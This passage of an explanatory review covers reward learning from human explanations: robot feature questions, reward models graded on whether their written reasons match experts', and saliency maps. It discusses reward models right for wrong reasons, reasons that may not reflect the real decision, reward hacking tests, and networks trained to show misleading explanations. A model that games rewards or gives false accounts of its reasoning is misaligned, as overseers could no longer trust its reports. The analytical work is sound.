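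Without the attention weights, the robot would take the early neglect as evidence that the person doesn't care about the feature. In the example with two paths, suppose someone who cares about the laptop neglects it in ten demonstrations, then gives five more after the question. If the choices occur in their expected proportions, fitting all 15 together gives the laptop a weight of about 0.26. Ignoring the first ten when fitting the laptop's weight gives the correct value of 1.

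### ASQ in simulation

In the main simulation, a robot arm carries a coffee cup near a laptop and a human. There are four features: distance to the laptop, distance to the human, height above the table and how upright the cup is. A simulated person gives 10 initial demonstrations that neglect one or two features, then up to five targeted ones. Two baselines choose the targeted features at random, one drawing a new feature for every demonstration and the other keeping its first choice. An oracle baseline is always given the features the person neglected. A learned reward's score is the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories it rates highest, divided by the range of true rewards in the test set.

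Over five random seeds, ASQ beat both random baselines and came close to the oracle, no matter which single feature the person had neglected. When that feature was height above the table, the reward was good from the start, because paths that are good on the other three features also tend to stay low. ASQ kept its advantage when the person neglected two features, but the size of the advantage varied by pair. After the researchers added irrelevant features, the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, ASQ with the language-model filter still matched or beat the random baselines.

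ASQ could hardly come close to the oracle unless its detector usually found the right feature. But the simulated people either attended to a feature fully or ignored it, like those who supplied the reference distributions. Real attention can drift within a single demonstration, which the researchers list as a limitation of the method. ASQ also didn't have to deal with a person who was indifferent to the feature, as long as the filter removed the four irrelevant objects. The simulations therefore show that ASQ can correct for neglect, but they barely test whether it can tell neglect from indifference.

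### Twelve people and a real robot

In the user study, 12 people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. The researchers told them all four goals beforehand: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. Each person taught the robot under three conditions, in which it asked for a demonstration without guidance, first showed how it would currently move, or named the feature it was unsure about. In every condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that was weak on distance to the human and three for one that was weak on distance to the laptop.

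The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set, trained a reward, and measured how much the normalised reward changed. It rose by 0.021 with the explanation, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. Both differences from the explanation condition were significant (p < 0.001) but small. The scale covers the whole range of true rewards in the test set, so the explanation improved the reward by about 2 per cent of that range.

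This comparison changes two things at once, because only the explanation condition used the attention weights. An ablation separates them:

| Condition | Attention weights | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | No | −0.018 |
| Watched the robot | No | −0.016 |
| Explanation | No | −0.017 |
| Explanation | Yes | +0.021 |

Without the attention weights, demonstrations given after an explanation were no more useful than the others. When the researchers applied the weights in all three conditions, the explanation condition still performed best, but no difference was significant (p ≥ 0.183). They argue that the weights are justified only after an explanation, since otherwise the robot cannot know what the person was attending to. That is true for the new demonstrations, but the robot decides which feature the initial demonstrations neglected before it says anything, so it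 could have discounted them for that feature in every condition. A baseline that did so would have been a fairer test of the explanation.

The explanation did change what people tried to do. They reported emphasising the weak feature in 23 of 24 tasks when the robot named it, compared with 15 after watching the robot and 20 without guidance. In 12 of those 23 tasks they emphasised only that feature, which they did once after watching the robot and never without guidance. Their demonstrations also varied more on the features the robot had not named, as one would expect if people were less careful about them.

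Yet the average distance from the laptop barely changed (0.378 without guidance and 0.380 with the explanation), while the spread between people grew from 0.062 to 0.137. Some took the robot's sentence as a request to keep as far from the laptop as possible, while others showed it a safe working distance and went closer than before. Like a saliency map, the sentence identifies a feature but not the direction of the robot's error. The researchers suggest showing the intended behaviour as well as naming the feature.

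Naming the feature did not make teaching noticeably easier. Average workload scores on a standard questionnaire were 25.6 with the explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot, and these differences could be due to chance. Demonstrations took about the same time in all conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. Some who preferred watching found it easier to correct a path they could see than to address a feature in the abstract. However, people were most likely to misjudge what was wrong after watching the robot.

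The explanation always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it. The study tests whether people can act on a correct diagnosis, not whether ASQ can make one from human demonstrations. A wrong diagnosis could do harm, because the loss would then give the initial demonstrations less weight for a feature they had covered well, while still relying on them for the one they had covered poorly. The researchers also told participants all four goals, so participants had no reason to be indifferent to the feature they were asked about. Outside the laboratory, someone who had never thought about the laptop might start avoiding it because the robot had mentioned it. Merker, Walker and Bobu propose that the robot first ask whether the feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

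## Language-model reward models trained on human reasons

The reward models used to train chatbots also learn from rankings. People compare two answers to a prompt, and a language model learns to give the better one a higher score, usually with the ranking loss. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer or have more bullet points, a reward for length or bullet points fits the comparisons too. A robot with four features can name the one it is unsure about, but chatbot answers have no such short list of features because two answers to the same question differ in so many ways.

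Many reward models return only a score. A generative reward model takes two answers, writes out its reasons, and then picks the better one. Developers usually train it only on whether its choice matches people's, which leaves the reasons unconstrained. But because the reasons are in plain words, researchers can compare them with the reasons people gave and also reward the model when they match.

### Matching reasons one to one

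*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from HelpSteer3, a public set of comparisons in which experts explained their preferences in their own words. GPT-5 splits the explanations into atomic reasons, each a single specific criticism of one answer, and drops vague remarks and points on which the experts contradict each other. This gives 1,000 comparisons with three to seven human reasons each.

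The reward model being tested lists five reasons in order of importance before its verdict. A second language model then scores how well each of these matches each human reason. The score is 0 if the point is missing, contradicted or too vague, and 1 if the same point appears with the same evidence. Each reason can be paired with only one reason from the other list, so a sweeping statement cannot earn credit for several specific ones. If $S_k$ is the highest total score that any such pairing achieves for comparison $k$, and $H_k$ is the set of human reasons, rationale consistency is

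$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

In words: it is the average share of the human reasons that the model also found.

In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred answer B. They objected that A doesn't mention Tips, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3's reasons match three of the experts' four, for a consistency of 0.75. o3-mini preferred B because it has a heading that gives the length as under 100 characters, uses emoji and labels its options clearly. None of these reasons match the experts', so its consistency is 0, although a test that checked only which answer the models chose would count both as correct.

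### The reward for one judgment

To train a reward model, Wang and colleagues replace the simple share with average precision, which also takes account of the order of the reasons:

$$AP = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_k P_k\, m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason has a match and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that have a match. The reward for the whole judgment is $AP$ if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

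Suppose there are four human reasons and the model's first, third and fourth reasons match. The precision at those positions is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so $AP$ is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75)/4 = 0.60. The table shows the reward for this and other lists of five reasons.

| Model's reasons that match | Reward, right verdict | Reward, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First, second and third | 0.75 | 0 |
| First, third and fourth | 0.60 | 0 |
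| Third, fourth and fifth | 0.36 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Because the reward multiplies the two factors, a correct verdict with no matching reasons receives zero. If the reward averaged them, that judgment would receive 0.5, which the model could get by guessing the verdict from emoji. The reward also needs the verdict factor, because when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its reasons.

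The training algorithm samples eight judgments of each comparison and reinforces the ones with above-average reward. If all eight verdicts are right, a reward based only on the verdict is the same for every judgment, so the model learns nothing from that comparison. With the product as the reward, the model still learns to prefer the better-reasoned judgments.

The product also gives no credit for a sound reason that the experts did not mention. Unmatched reasons at the end of the list do not lower the reward. The limit of five reasons applies only in testing, so during training a model can raise its reward by adding reasons until another one matches. If its first three reasons match and the tenth also matches, its reward rises from 0.75 to 0.85. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies a score for reasons by the correctness of the verdict, but it limits the number of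 claims that count to the length of the reference list. If that list has four items, only the model's first four claims count.

### What training on reasons changed

The best of the 19 models Wang and colleagues tested had a consistency of only about 0.4. Consistency was almost 50 per cent lower for o3-mini than for o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The study does not measure how well one group of experts would match another's reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to bad reasoning. Using a different language model to match the reasons barely changed the scores, but both models could still disagree with a person.

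Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually describes a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training to protect them. o3-mini's remarks about emoji are evidence that it used a shortcut, but not that it planned to mislead anyone.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, it lowered consistency from 25 per cent to 21, whereas training on the product raised it to 37. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 per cent to 62 with verdict-only training and fell almost to zero with the product. This fall is partly expected, because the human reasons are all criticisms and praise cannot match them well. On 207 creative-writing comparisons with reasons from other annotators, training on the product raised consistency only from 23.9 per cent to 25.3,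 which could be chance, but verdict-only training reduced it to 16.8.

The verdicts also improved. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content despite differences in style, and on JudgeBench, which uses hard knowledge and reasoning problems.

| Reward model | Training signal | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
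| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Wang and colleagues then used the two larger reward models to train a chatbot. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena Hard v2, the chatbot scored 41.1 per cent before this training, 62.0 after training with the verdict-only reward model and 69.1 after training with the other. On the hard prompts, it scored 19.1 and 21.2 per cent after training with the two models, and the confidence intervals overlap.

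### Spurious correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, have a better name for right verdicts with wrong reasons: spurious correctness. They measure it as a share of the right verdicts:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{right verdicts with wrong reasons}}{\text{right verdicts}}$$

A language model reads a reference explanation, picks out the factors that decided the comparison, and checks whether the reward model named them. If the reference cites a calculation error and the reward model cites poor tone, its reasons count as wrong.

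A reward model's reasons might matter as well as its verdicts. On HelpSteer3, two open reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, gave the right verdict in 74.7 and 74.1 per cent of comparisons. But the reasons were wrong for 59.0 per cent of RRM-32B's right verdicts and 40.0 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues trained the same small chatbot with each model. The chatbot's reward rose steadily in both cases, but its average score on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

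The R-Align training method gives a reward of 1 if both the verdict and the reasons are right, and 0 otherwise. The next table compares it with verdict-only training on HelpSteer3. The last column is the chatbot's average score on eight benchmarks after training with each reward model. The chatbot's average was 53.9 before this training.

| Reward model | Right verdicts | Spurious correctness | Chatbot's average score |
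|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

R-Align produced the better chatbot at both sizes, though not on every benchmark. With the 8B reward model, the chatbot's score for following precise instructions fell from 32.0 to 26.9, compared with 30.3 under verdict-only training.

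Lai and colleagues also report that the share of comparisons with both a right verdict and right reasons predicts the chatbot's score far better than accuracy does, with correlations on HelpSteer3 of 0.95 and 0.37. These figures appear to come from just seven reward models, the six in the table and RRM-32B. Without RRM-32B the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81, so almost all of the gap comes from that one model.

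The references are a further weakness. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro combined the experts' comments into one explanation. For most of the other data, it was given the preferred answer and had to justify it. If nothing important separated the answers, it was told to explain the preference by minor factors such as tone or brevity. Gemini-3-Pro also did the checking for the benchmark, and it had the lowest spurious correctness of all the models tested (5.6 per cent on HelpSteer3), probably in part because its reasons resemble the references it wrote. However, its checks agreed well with those of human annotators in 53 cases that Lai and colleagues asked them to assess.

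The two papers' measures give very different results even on the same data. GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the right reasons for 88 per cent of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3 by Lai and colleagues' measure, while no model in Wang and colleagues' study recovered much more than 40 per cent of the human reasons. Lai and colleagues count only the factors that decided the comparison, while Wang and colleagues count every criticism the experts made.

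### Whether the written reason produced the verdict

The main objection to this approach is that a model's written reason may have nothing to do with how it reached its verdict. A reward model could favour an answer for its length and then give the kind of criticism that experts usually make. Comparing its reasons with the experts' would not reveal this, and training it to match them might teach it to write more convincing false explanations.

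Wang and colleagues provide some evidence against the extreme version of this worry. Training on reasons made the verdicts more accurate, so it changed more than the wording of the reasons. But this does not show that a particular reason led to a particular verdict, and their experiment with a reward for reasons alone shows that reasons and verdicts can diverge. Their product reward also does not require the reasons to support the verdict. In the Tips example, a model could choose B and give as its only reason that B leaves out playing in advance. The judgment would earn 0.25 for matching one of the four human reasons, even though that reason counts against B.

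R-Align has the same gap, and its reference explanations make it worse because many were written to fit a known verdict. Training on such explanations can make a model look more coherent. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), models trained on explanations written to fit the right answer gave reasons consistent with their own answers about 7 percentage points more often than models rewarded for the answer alone. A model that decides first and explains afterwards can also achieve this consistency, since it only requires the stated reasons to match the answer.

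Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, check whether the reasons support the verdict without using a reference explanation. Their method, DeCert, scores whether the claims are true and follow from one another, whether they cover the important differences, and whether they are enough to justify the verdict. For the last score, DeCert assumes that anything the model left out counts as heavily as possible against the verdict. For example, accuracy might have a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3. If the model shows that A is clearly more accurate and does not mention style, A leads by at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 even if B is far better in style. If it shows only that A has the better style, A could trail by 0.4, so the reasons do not justify choosing A.

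Unlike the product, DeCert also always ranks a right verdict above a wrong one, and it uses the quality of the reasons to rank judgments with the same verdict. Compared with verdict-only training, this raised an 8B model's accuracy from 73.5 to 76.2 per cent on RM-Bench, and from 48.3 to 52.0 per cent on JudgeBench, where a comparison counted as correct only if the model got it right with the answers in both orders. (These scores are not comparable with Wang and colleagues'. RewardAnything-8B, an older reward model, has 83.1 per cent on RM-Bench in Wang and colleagues' table and 71.7 in Sun and colleagues'.) A verdict that follows from sound reasons is easier to check, but the model may still have reached it in some other way.

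In RightDiff, Chen and colleagues try to keep the training examples free of reasons written to justify a verdict already chosen. A teacher model first lists the differences between two answers and marks each as important or not. It then writes the judging criteria from the prompt and that list, without the answers. It is never given the correct verdict. This makes it harder for the teacher to write criteria that fit a preferred answer, though the list of differences could still be biased. The reward model trained on these examples, however, has both answers in view throughout, so nothing prevents it from choosing one before it writes its criteria.

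### Editing the answer to test the reason

A more direct test is to change the feature a reason cites and see whether the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models that return only a score. A separate language model reads two answers and proposes reasons why one scored higher. For each reason, another model adds the cited feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reason passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

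For the car, the equivalent test would be removing the dog from a scene with a human and a dog. With the intended weights, the penalty for driving on would shrink from −3 to −2. With the weights (−3, 0), it would stay at −3, so an explanation that mentioned the dog would fail the test, even if it sounded sensible.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is why cattle can fly, and the proposed reason one answer scores higher is that it responds directly before giving context. As predicted, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the direct opening from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. But the lower-scoring answer had wrongly suggested that cattle have wings, so the added sentence also made it more accurate, which may be why its score rose.

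The explainer first learns from reasons written by GPT-4o, and then from examples of its own reasons that passed both tests and ones that did not. After this second round, 38 to 48 per cent of its reasons passed, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35 to 38 per cent of GPT-4o's. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so a quarter of the reasons would pass if scores moved up or down at random after an edit.

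The same explainers did much better on an easier test, in which another language model saw only the reason and the two answers and had to identify the one the reward model preferred. It was right 82 to 92 per cent of the time. Many reasons therefore describe the preferred answer correctly but fail when someone edits the feature they name. The objection predicts this gap, which a comparison with human reasons could not reveal.

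He and colleagues also used the reasons to repair the reward models. They kept the reasons that passed both tests in cases where the reward model disagreed with people, and grouped them into biases such as padding and needlessly polished language. They then added these features to the worse answers in ordinary preference data and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better ones. One reward model's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 per cent to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so less than a third of the gain came from the explanations. On a second test, JudgeBiasBench, accuracy rose from 69.0 per cent to 74.5, compared with 70.1 with ordinary data, so most of that gain came from the explanations.

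Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues apply such edits to a generative reward model, although its written reasons would be well suited to this kind of test. In the Tips example, a researcher could shorten A's advertisements to fewer than 100 characters and run o3 again. If their length had counted against A, o3 should choose B less often, or at least stop citing the limit. To test o3-mini, the researcher could delete B's heading and emoji and leave the advertisements unchanged. If o3-mini then switched to A, its reasons would have been poor but accurate about why it had chosen B.

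## The losses compared, and what each can correct

Gradient explanations, gaze maps and experts' written criticisms all become terms in a training objective. They differ in what the learner can learn from them: whether a feature matters (relevance), whether it is good or bad (sign), how much it counts (size), or whether the learner lacks it.

| Method | Who gives the signal | Content of the signal | What the learner penalises | Hard or soft | What it can convey |
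|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEALE, oracle gradient | Tester | Exact attribution at a state | Distance between this and its own attribution | Hard for linear rewards, soft for networks | Relevance, sign, relative size |
| REVEALE, ranked explanations | Tester | Which of two attributions is better | An attribution closer to the worse one | Hard for linear rewards, soft for networks | Part of all three |
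| Gaze loss | Player | Where the player looked | Too little activation there | Soft | Relevance of places |
| Feature question, Basu and colleagues | Passenger | The feature that decided a comparison | Weights that make the answer unlikely | Soft | Relevance, rough size |
| Descriptions and feature comparisons, Peng and colleagues | Person choosing | Features that mattered, and the better option on each | Wrong order after swapping the other features, or on one feature | Soft | Relevance, sign |
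| Split reward in the two-cube experiments | Program standing in for a person | Written reason | Reward differences unrelated to the reason | Soft | Relevance |
| Marked steps, Karalus | Program standing in for a person | Steps that mattered | Low sensitivity there, high sensitivity elsewhere | Soft | Relevance of moments |
| PREDILECT | Person, through GPT-4 | Good and bad stretches | Low reward for good ones, high reward for bad ones | Soft | Sign of moments |
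| ITERS | Program standing in for a user | Unwanted behaviour and the reason | Similar behaviour, when the policy trains | Soft | A missing penalty |
| Masked IRL | Person, through GPT-4o | Parts of the state that matter | Reward changes when other parts change | Soft | Relevance |
| FERL | Person guiding the robot | Traces of one feature, then a push | Wrong order of states along a trace | Soft | A missing feature; sign and size from the push |
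| ASQ | Person guiding the robot | Demonstrations about one feature | Poor fit, weighted by attention | Soft | Sign, size |
| Rationale consistency | Experts | Written criticisms | Unmatched reasons and wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts earn nothing | Relevance, and sign in words |

Several of the signals, including gaze and masks, show which features are relevant but not whether each one is good or bad. The learner has to get that from the rankings or demonstrations, which works if they show it clearly. The car's recordings show only that the human and the dog together are bad.

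### One form for most of the losses

REVEALE for networks, Masked IRL, PREDILECT and the marked steps all minimise

$$L(\theta) = L_D(\theta) + \lambda\, L_E(\theta)$$

where $L_D$ measures the fit to rankings or demonstrations and $L_E$ the disagreement with the feedback. (The marked steps add one more small term.) The gaze objective multiplies the two terms by 1 − α and α, which is the same form with λ = α/(1 − α). The nine values of α that Saran, Zhang and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 0.9, therefore correspond to values of λ from about 0.001 to 9.

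Basu and colleagues' method multiplies two likelihoods. The negative logarithm of a product is a sum, so their method also has a data loss and an explanation loss, with λ = 1. The balance between them depends on how noisy each answer is assumed to be. A hard constraint gives some reward functions a likelihood of zero and therefore an infinite loss, which no improvement in the data loss can offset.

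Other methods put the feedback into the data. Peng and colleagues train on swapped pairs with the ordinary ranking loss. ASQ collects new demonstrations, but also adds attention weights to the likelihood. FERL trains a new feature before it changes the reward. Changing the data needs no λ, but someone has to be able to make the change. Peng and colleagues warn that swapping a single feature may be hard in text, where nobody can just exchange the toxicity of two answers.

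Wang and colleagues' reward for written judgments multiplies the score for the reasons by the correctness of the verdict, so it does not fit the sum.

### The car example under each signal

The next table applies each signal to the car as a condition that the weights must meet. The car's intended weights for human and dog are (−2, −1), and the four wrong candidates are (−3, 0), (−5, +2), (−6, +3) and (−1, −2). Each pair sums to −3, so the wrong candidates fit the recordings exactly as well as the intended weights.

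| Signal | Condition on the weights | Wrong candidates that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze on both, or a mask that keeps both | None | All four |
| Highlight on the moment of stopping | None | All four |
| "Because of the dog" | The dog's weight is not zero | (−5, +2), (−6, +3), (−1, −2) |
| "Stopping for the dog is better" | The dog's weight is negative | (−1, −2) |
| Oracle saliency map with scores 2 and 1 | The human counts twice as much, with either sign | (−6, +3) |
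| (−1.5, −1.5) ranked above (−3, 0) | The dog's weight is below 0.41 times the human's | (−1, −2) |
| Oracle gradient | The weights are proportional to (−2, −1) | None |
| One ranked pair with a dog alone | The dog's weight is negative | (−1, −2) |
| Many such pairs, with 73% of labels favouring stopping | The dog's weight is −1 | None |

When the driver names the dog, the answer shows that the dog's weight is not zero, but not whether it is positive or negative. Under Basu and colleagues' formula, the same answer would be strong evidence against a reward for driving at dogs, but only because the formula assumes that every feature describes something people want.

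The oracle gradient is the only single answer that determines the weights, but it is also the hardest for the tester to give. Two easier answers can together determine them. The saliency map still allows the weights (−6, +3), and the sentence "stopping for the dog is better" rules them out. A tester who can say roughly how much each feature counts, and separately whether it is good or bad, has therefore given the whole gradient. None of the methods in the first table combines these two answers, although a saliency map's main weakness is the missing sign.

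Demonstrations with a dog alone also settle the weights, but only if the driver's choices vary as the Bradley-Terry model expects. In that case, 73 per cent of the choices favour stopping when the dog's weight is −1, and because the recordings give a sum of −3, the human's weight must be −2. If the labels are always right, they show only that the dog's weight is negative. Even a weight of +1 for the human and −4 for the dog, which rewards the car for driving at a human, would fit these labels. An error-free oracle is therefore less informative here than a fallible driver, whose frequency of mistakes shows how much the dog matters. To get the order of importance from an oracle, someone would have to stage a case in which the car can avoid only one of the two.

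### Choosing λ

On the car's recordings, any positive λ leads to the same weights with enough training, because the ranking loss does not depend on how the weight is split between human and dog. The value of λ matters where the feedback and the data conflict, or where a network cannot fit both.

Researchers usually find λ by trial and error. Saran, Zhang and colleagues list the need for extensive tuning as a limitation of their gaze loss, and Mahmud and colleagues do not give the λ they used. In a game, researchers can compare finished policies by their score. Researchers who learn a reward because nobody can write it down have no such score, and held-out recordings can't replace it because they contain the same false links as the training data.

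A weighted sum may also miss the best compromise. Suppose three networks are available. One has a data loss of 0 and an explanation loss of 1, another has 1 and 0, and a third has 0.6 for both. Their totals are λ, 1 and 0.6 + 0.6λ. For the third to have the lowest total, λ would have to be both above 1.5 and below 0.67, so no λ selects it. Saran, Zhang and colleagues raise this problem, which occurs when the curve of best available trade-offs is concave. They point to a method by Platt and Barr that sets a target for one loss and minimises the other, and that works whatever the curve's shape. With an upper limit of 0.6 on the explanation loss, the learner would choose the third network. A limit is also easier to explain to a tester than λ, because it is the most that the learner's reasons may differ from theirs.

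### When the feedback is wrong

A single wrong answer can permanently rule out the intended reward if the learner treats it as a hard constraint. With a soft penalty, the damage depends on the data. Suppose a language model wrongly labels the dog as irrelevant, and the loss therefore includes a penalty equal to the absolute value of the dog's weight. The data also include some choices involving a dog alone, in the proportions that the intended weights predict. The table gives the dog's weight after training, which should be −1.

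| Choices with a dog alone | Hard mask | Penalty applied once | Penalty of a tenth with every choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.95 | −0.54 |

New data gradually correct a mistake that enters the loss once. If the same mistake enters with every demonstration, the penalty it adds grows as fast as the evidence against it, so the bias never shrinks. Masked IRL has this problem when the language model misreads an instruction the same way each time.

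If the data include no choices involving a dog alone, even the smallest penalty moves the dog's weight to zero, and the human's weight goes to −3 to keep the sum the same. The soft penalty then does the same harm as the hard mask. This limits the usual argument for soft penalties, since people give explanations mainly to settle what the data don't determine.

A soft loss also helps when only some of the answers are right. Suppose a tester supplies ten gradients for the car, nine of them (−2, −1) and one (−3, 0). No weights can satisfy all ten as hard constraints. If the learner minimises the total Euclidean distance, the weights are exactly (−2, −1), matching the nine answers that agree. If it minimises the total squared distance, the weights are the average, (−2.1, −0.9). The unsquared distance is therefore safer when most answers are right and a few are badly wrong.

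Hard constraints on linear rewards would be easy to soften. If the tester ranks 98 per cent of explanations correctly, the learner could multiply a reward function's probability by 0.98 for each ranking it satisfies and by 0.02 for each one it violates. One wrong ranking would then make the intended reward 49 times less probable relative to a rival that satisfies that ranking, and one correct ranking that the rival violates would restore the original ratio. For language-model masks, Hwang and colleagues suggest adding estimates of uncertainty. A mask could then hold probabilities instead of zeros and ones, with a smaller penalty where the uncertainty is high.

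### Whether an explanation depends on the network

Even correct feedback is wasted if the learner's explanation does not describe its reward. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two basic tests for explanations of image classifiers. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input. The other trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels, so it memorises the training images and does no better than chance on new ones. In both tests, an explanation that describes the network should change.

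Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed. Its maps barely changed as the researchers randomised the weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

Keeping or dropping the signs also affected the result here. Two methods that multiply gradients by the input produced maps that still showed the shape of a bird after much of the network had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar to the original, but when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Taking absolute values can therefore hide changes to the network.

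*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the tests and highlighted the object that mattered. A failed test may therefore reflect the images as much as the explanation method.

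As Adebayo and colleagues point out, the gradient of a linear reward is its vector of weights, so it automatically passes the tests. But the weights (−3, 0) and (−2, −1) both pass. The tests can show that an explanation doesn't depend on the network, but not that the network has learned the right reward.

### Training a network to display chosen explanations

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, used an explanation loss to make networks' explanations misleading. They fine-tuned trained image classifiers on the classification loss plus λ times a penalty on the attributions. In one version, the penalty is the squared distance between the network's heatmap and a fixed pattern, such as the border of the image. Training on an oracle explanation uses the same calculation with a different target.

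The heatmaps changed as intended, even on new images, while accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. The methods fooled included Grad-CAM, which had passed the sanity checks. Another network, trained to predict income, relied on race and sex. After the manipulation, it had essentially the same accuracy, but its explanation gave neither feature any importance.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the networks had changed their reasoning by altering parts of the images in the order of importance given by each heatmap and measuring how quickly the predictions got worse. The original heatmap identified the important parts equally well for the network before and after manipulation, while the new heatmap did worse than a random order. The manipulation had therefore changed the explanation, but the network still used much the same parts of the image.

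Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved why this is possible in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Training fixes a network's output only on inputs like those in the data, which usually vary in far fewer directions than there are input features. In the remaining directions, the gradient can be almost anything. One of their examples is a loan model with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. A bank adds the applicant's taxes as an input, which are always 0.4 times income, and then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. That term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks negligible.

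The human and the dog are tied together in the same way as income and taxes. With a linear reward this does no harm to REVEALE, because changing the gradient also changes the reward for a dog alone. Matching the oracle's gradient therefore corrects the reward. With a nonlinear reward it may not. Consider

$$R(h, d) = -2h - d + (h - d)^2$$

In all of the recordings, $h = d$, so the last term and its derivative are zero. The reward is correct on the recordings, its gradient is (−2, −1), and the ranking and explanation losses are as low as for the intended reward. But for a dog alone, the reward for driving on is −1 + 1 = 0, so the car ignores the dog. If the last term is three times as large, the reward is +2.

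LIME would not reliably expose this either. If it gives equal weight to the four combinations of human and dog, its coefficients are again −2 and −1. The only sign of the problem is that the linear fit misses each of the four rewards by 0.5, which a tester who sees only the coefficients would not notice.

Anders and colleagues propose a more robust explanation that keeps only the part of the gradient lying along the data. For the car, the gradients (−2, −1), (−3, 0) and (−5, +2) all become (−1.5, −1.5). This removes the part a bank could manipulate, but a tester needs that part because it describes what happens when the human and dog inputs differ.

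These manipulations were deliberate, but ordinary training also follows whatever change lowers the loss most easily. Heo and colleagues trained networks to produce false explanations, while the classification loss favoured continued use of the parts of the image that worked. When Ross and colleagues penalised attention to misleading grey squares, the digits themselves predicted the labels equally well, and the network's behaviour improved. An explanation loss is probably most likely to change the reward itself when the data contain a good alternative to the feature it discourages.

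### Testing the reward on altered inputs

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used explanations to form guesses and tested them by changing the input. In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from the states before and after each move. Its gradients depended almost entirely on the later state, but the true rule needs the earlier one, since the agent covers the goal when it arrives. They guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal was visible.

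Hand-made inputs confirmed this. The output was close to 1 with the goal removed, close to 0 with two goals and the agent on one of them, and negative with many goals. The network had learned this rule even though its training data contained the true reward, with no human error.

In the Atari game Seaquest, another network relied mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. Removing the display made the learned reward much noisier. Yet a policy trained on the noisy reward scored 540, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display present, the scores were 712 and 1,746. In the grid world, too, the strange rule still led to good behaviour when the researchers added a second goal. A suspicious explanation therefore does not always mean a bad policy. An explanation loss can also penalise harmless differences. Doubling the reward leaves the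 best policy unchanged but doubles the gradient, which the Euclidean distance that REVEALE uses for networks counts as an error. Michaud and colleagues also warn that explanations that reveal no problem can give a false sense of security.

For the car, this approach means computing the reward for a dog alone, without driving. The nonlinear reward above would return 0, which would reveal the error. But someone has to think of that input, and REVEALE is meant to make such foresight unnecessary. A program could remove named features one at a time if the list is short, but a person or another model has to make each change to an image.

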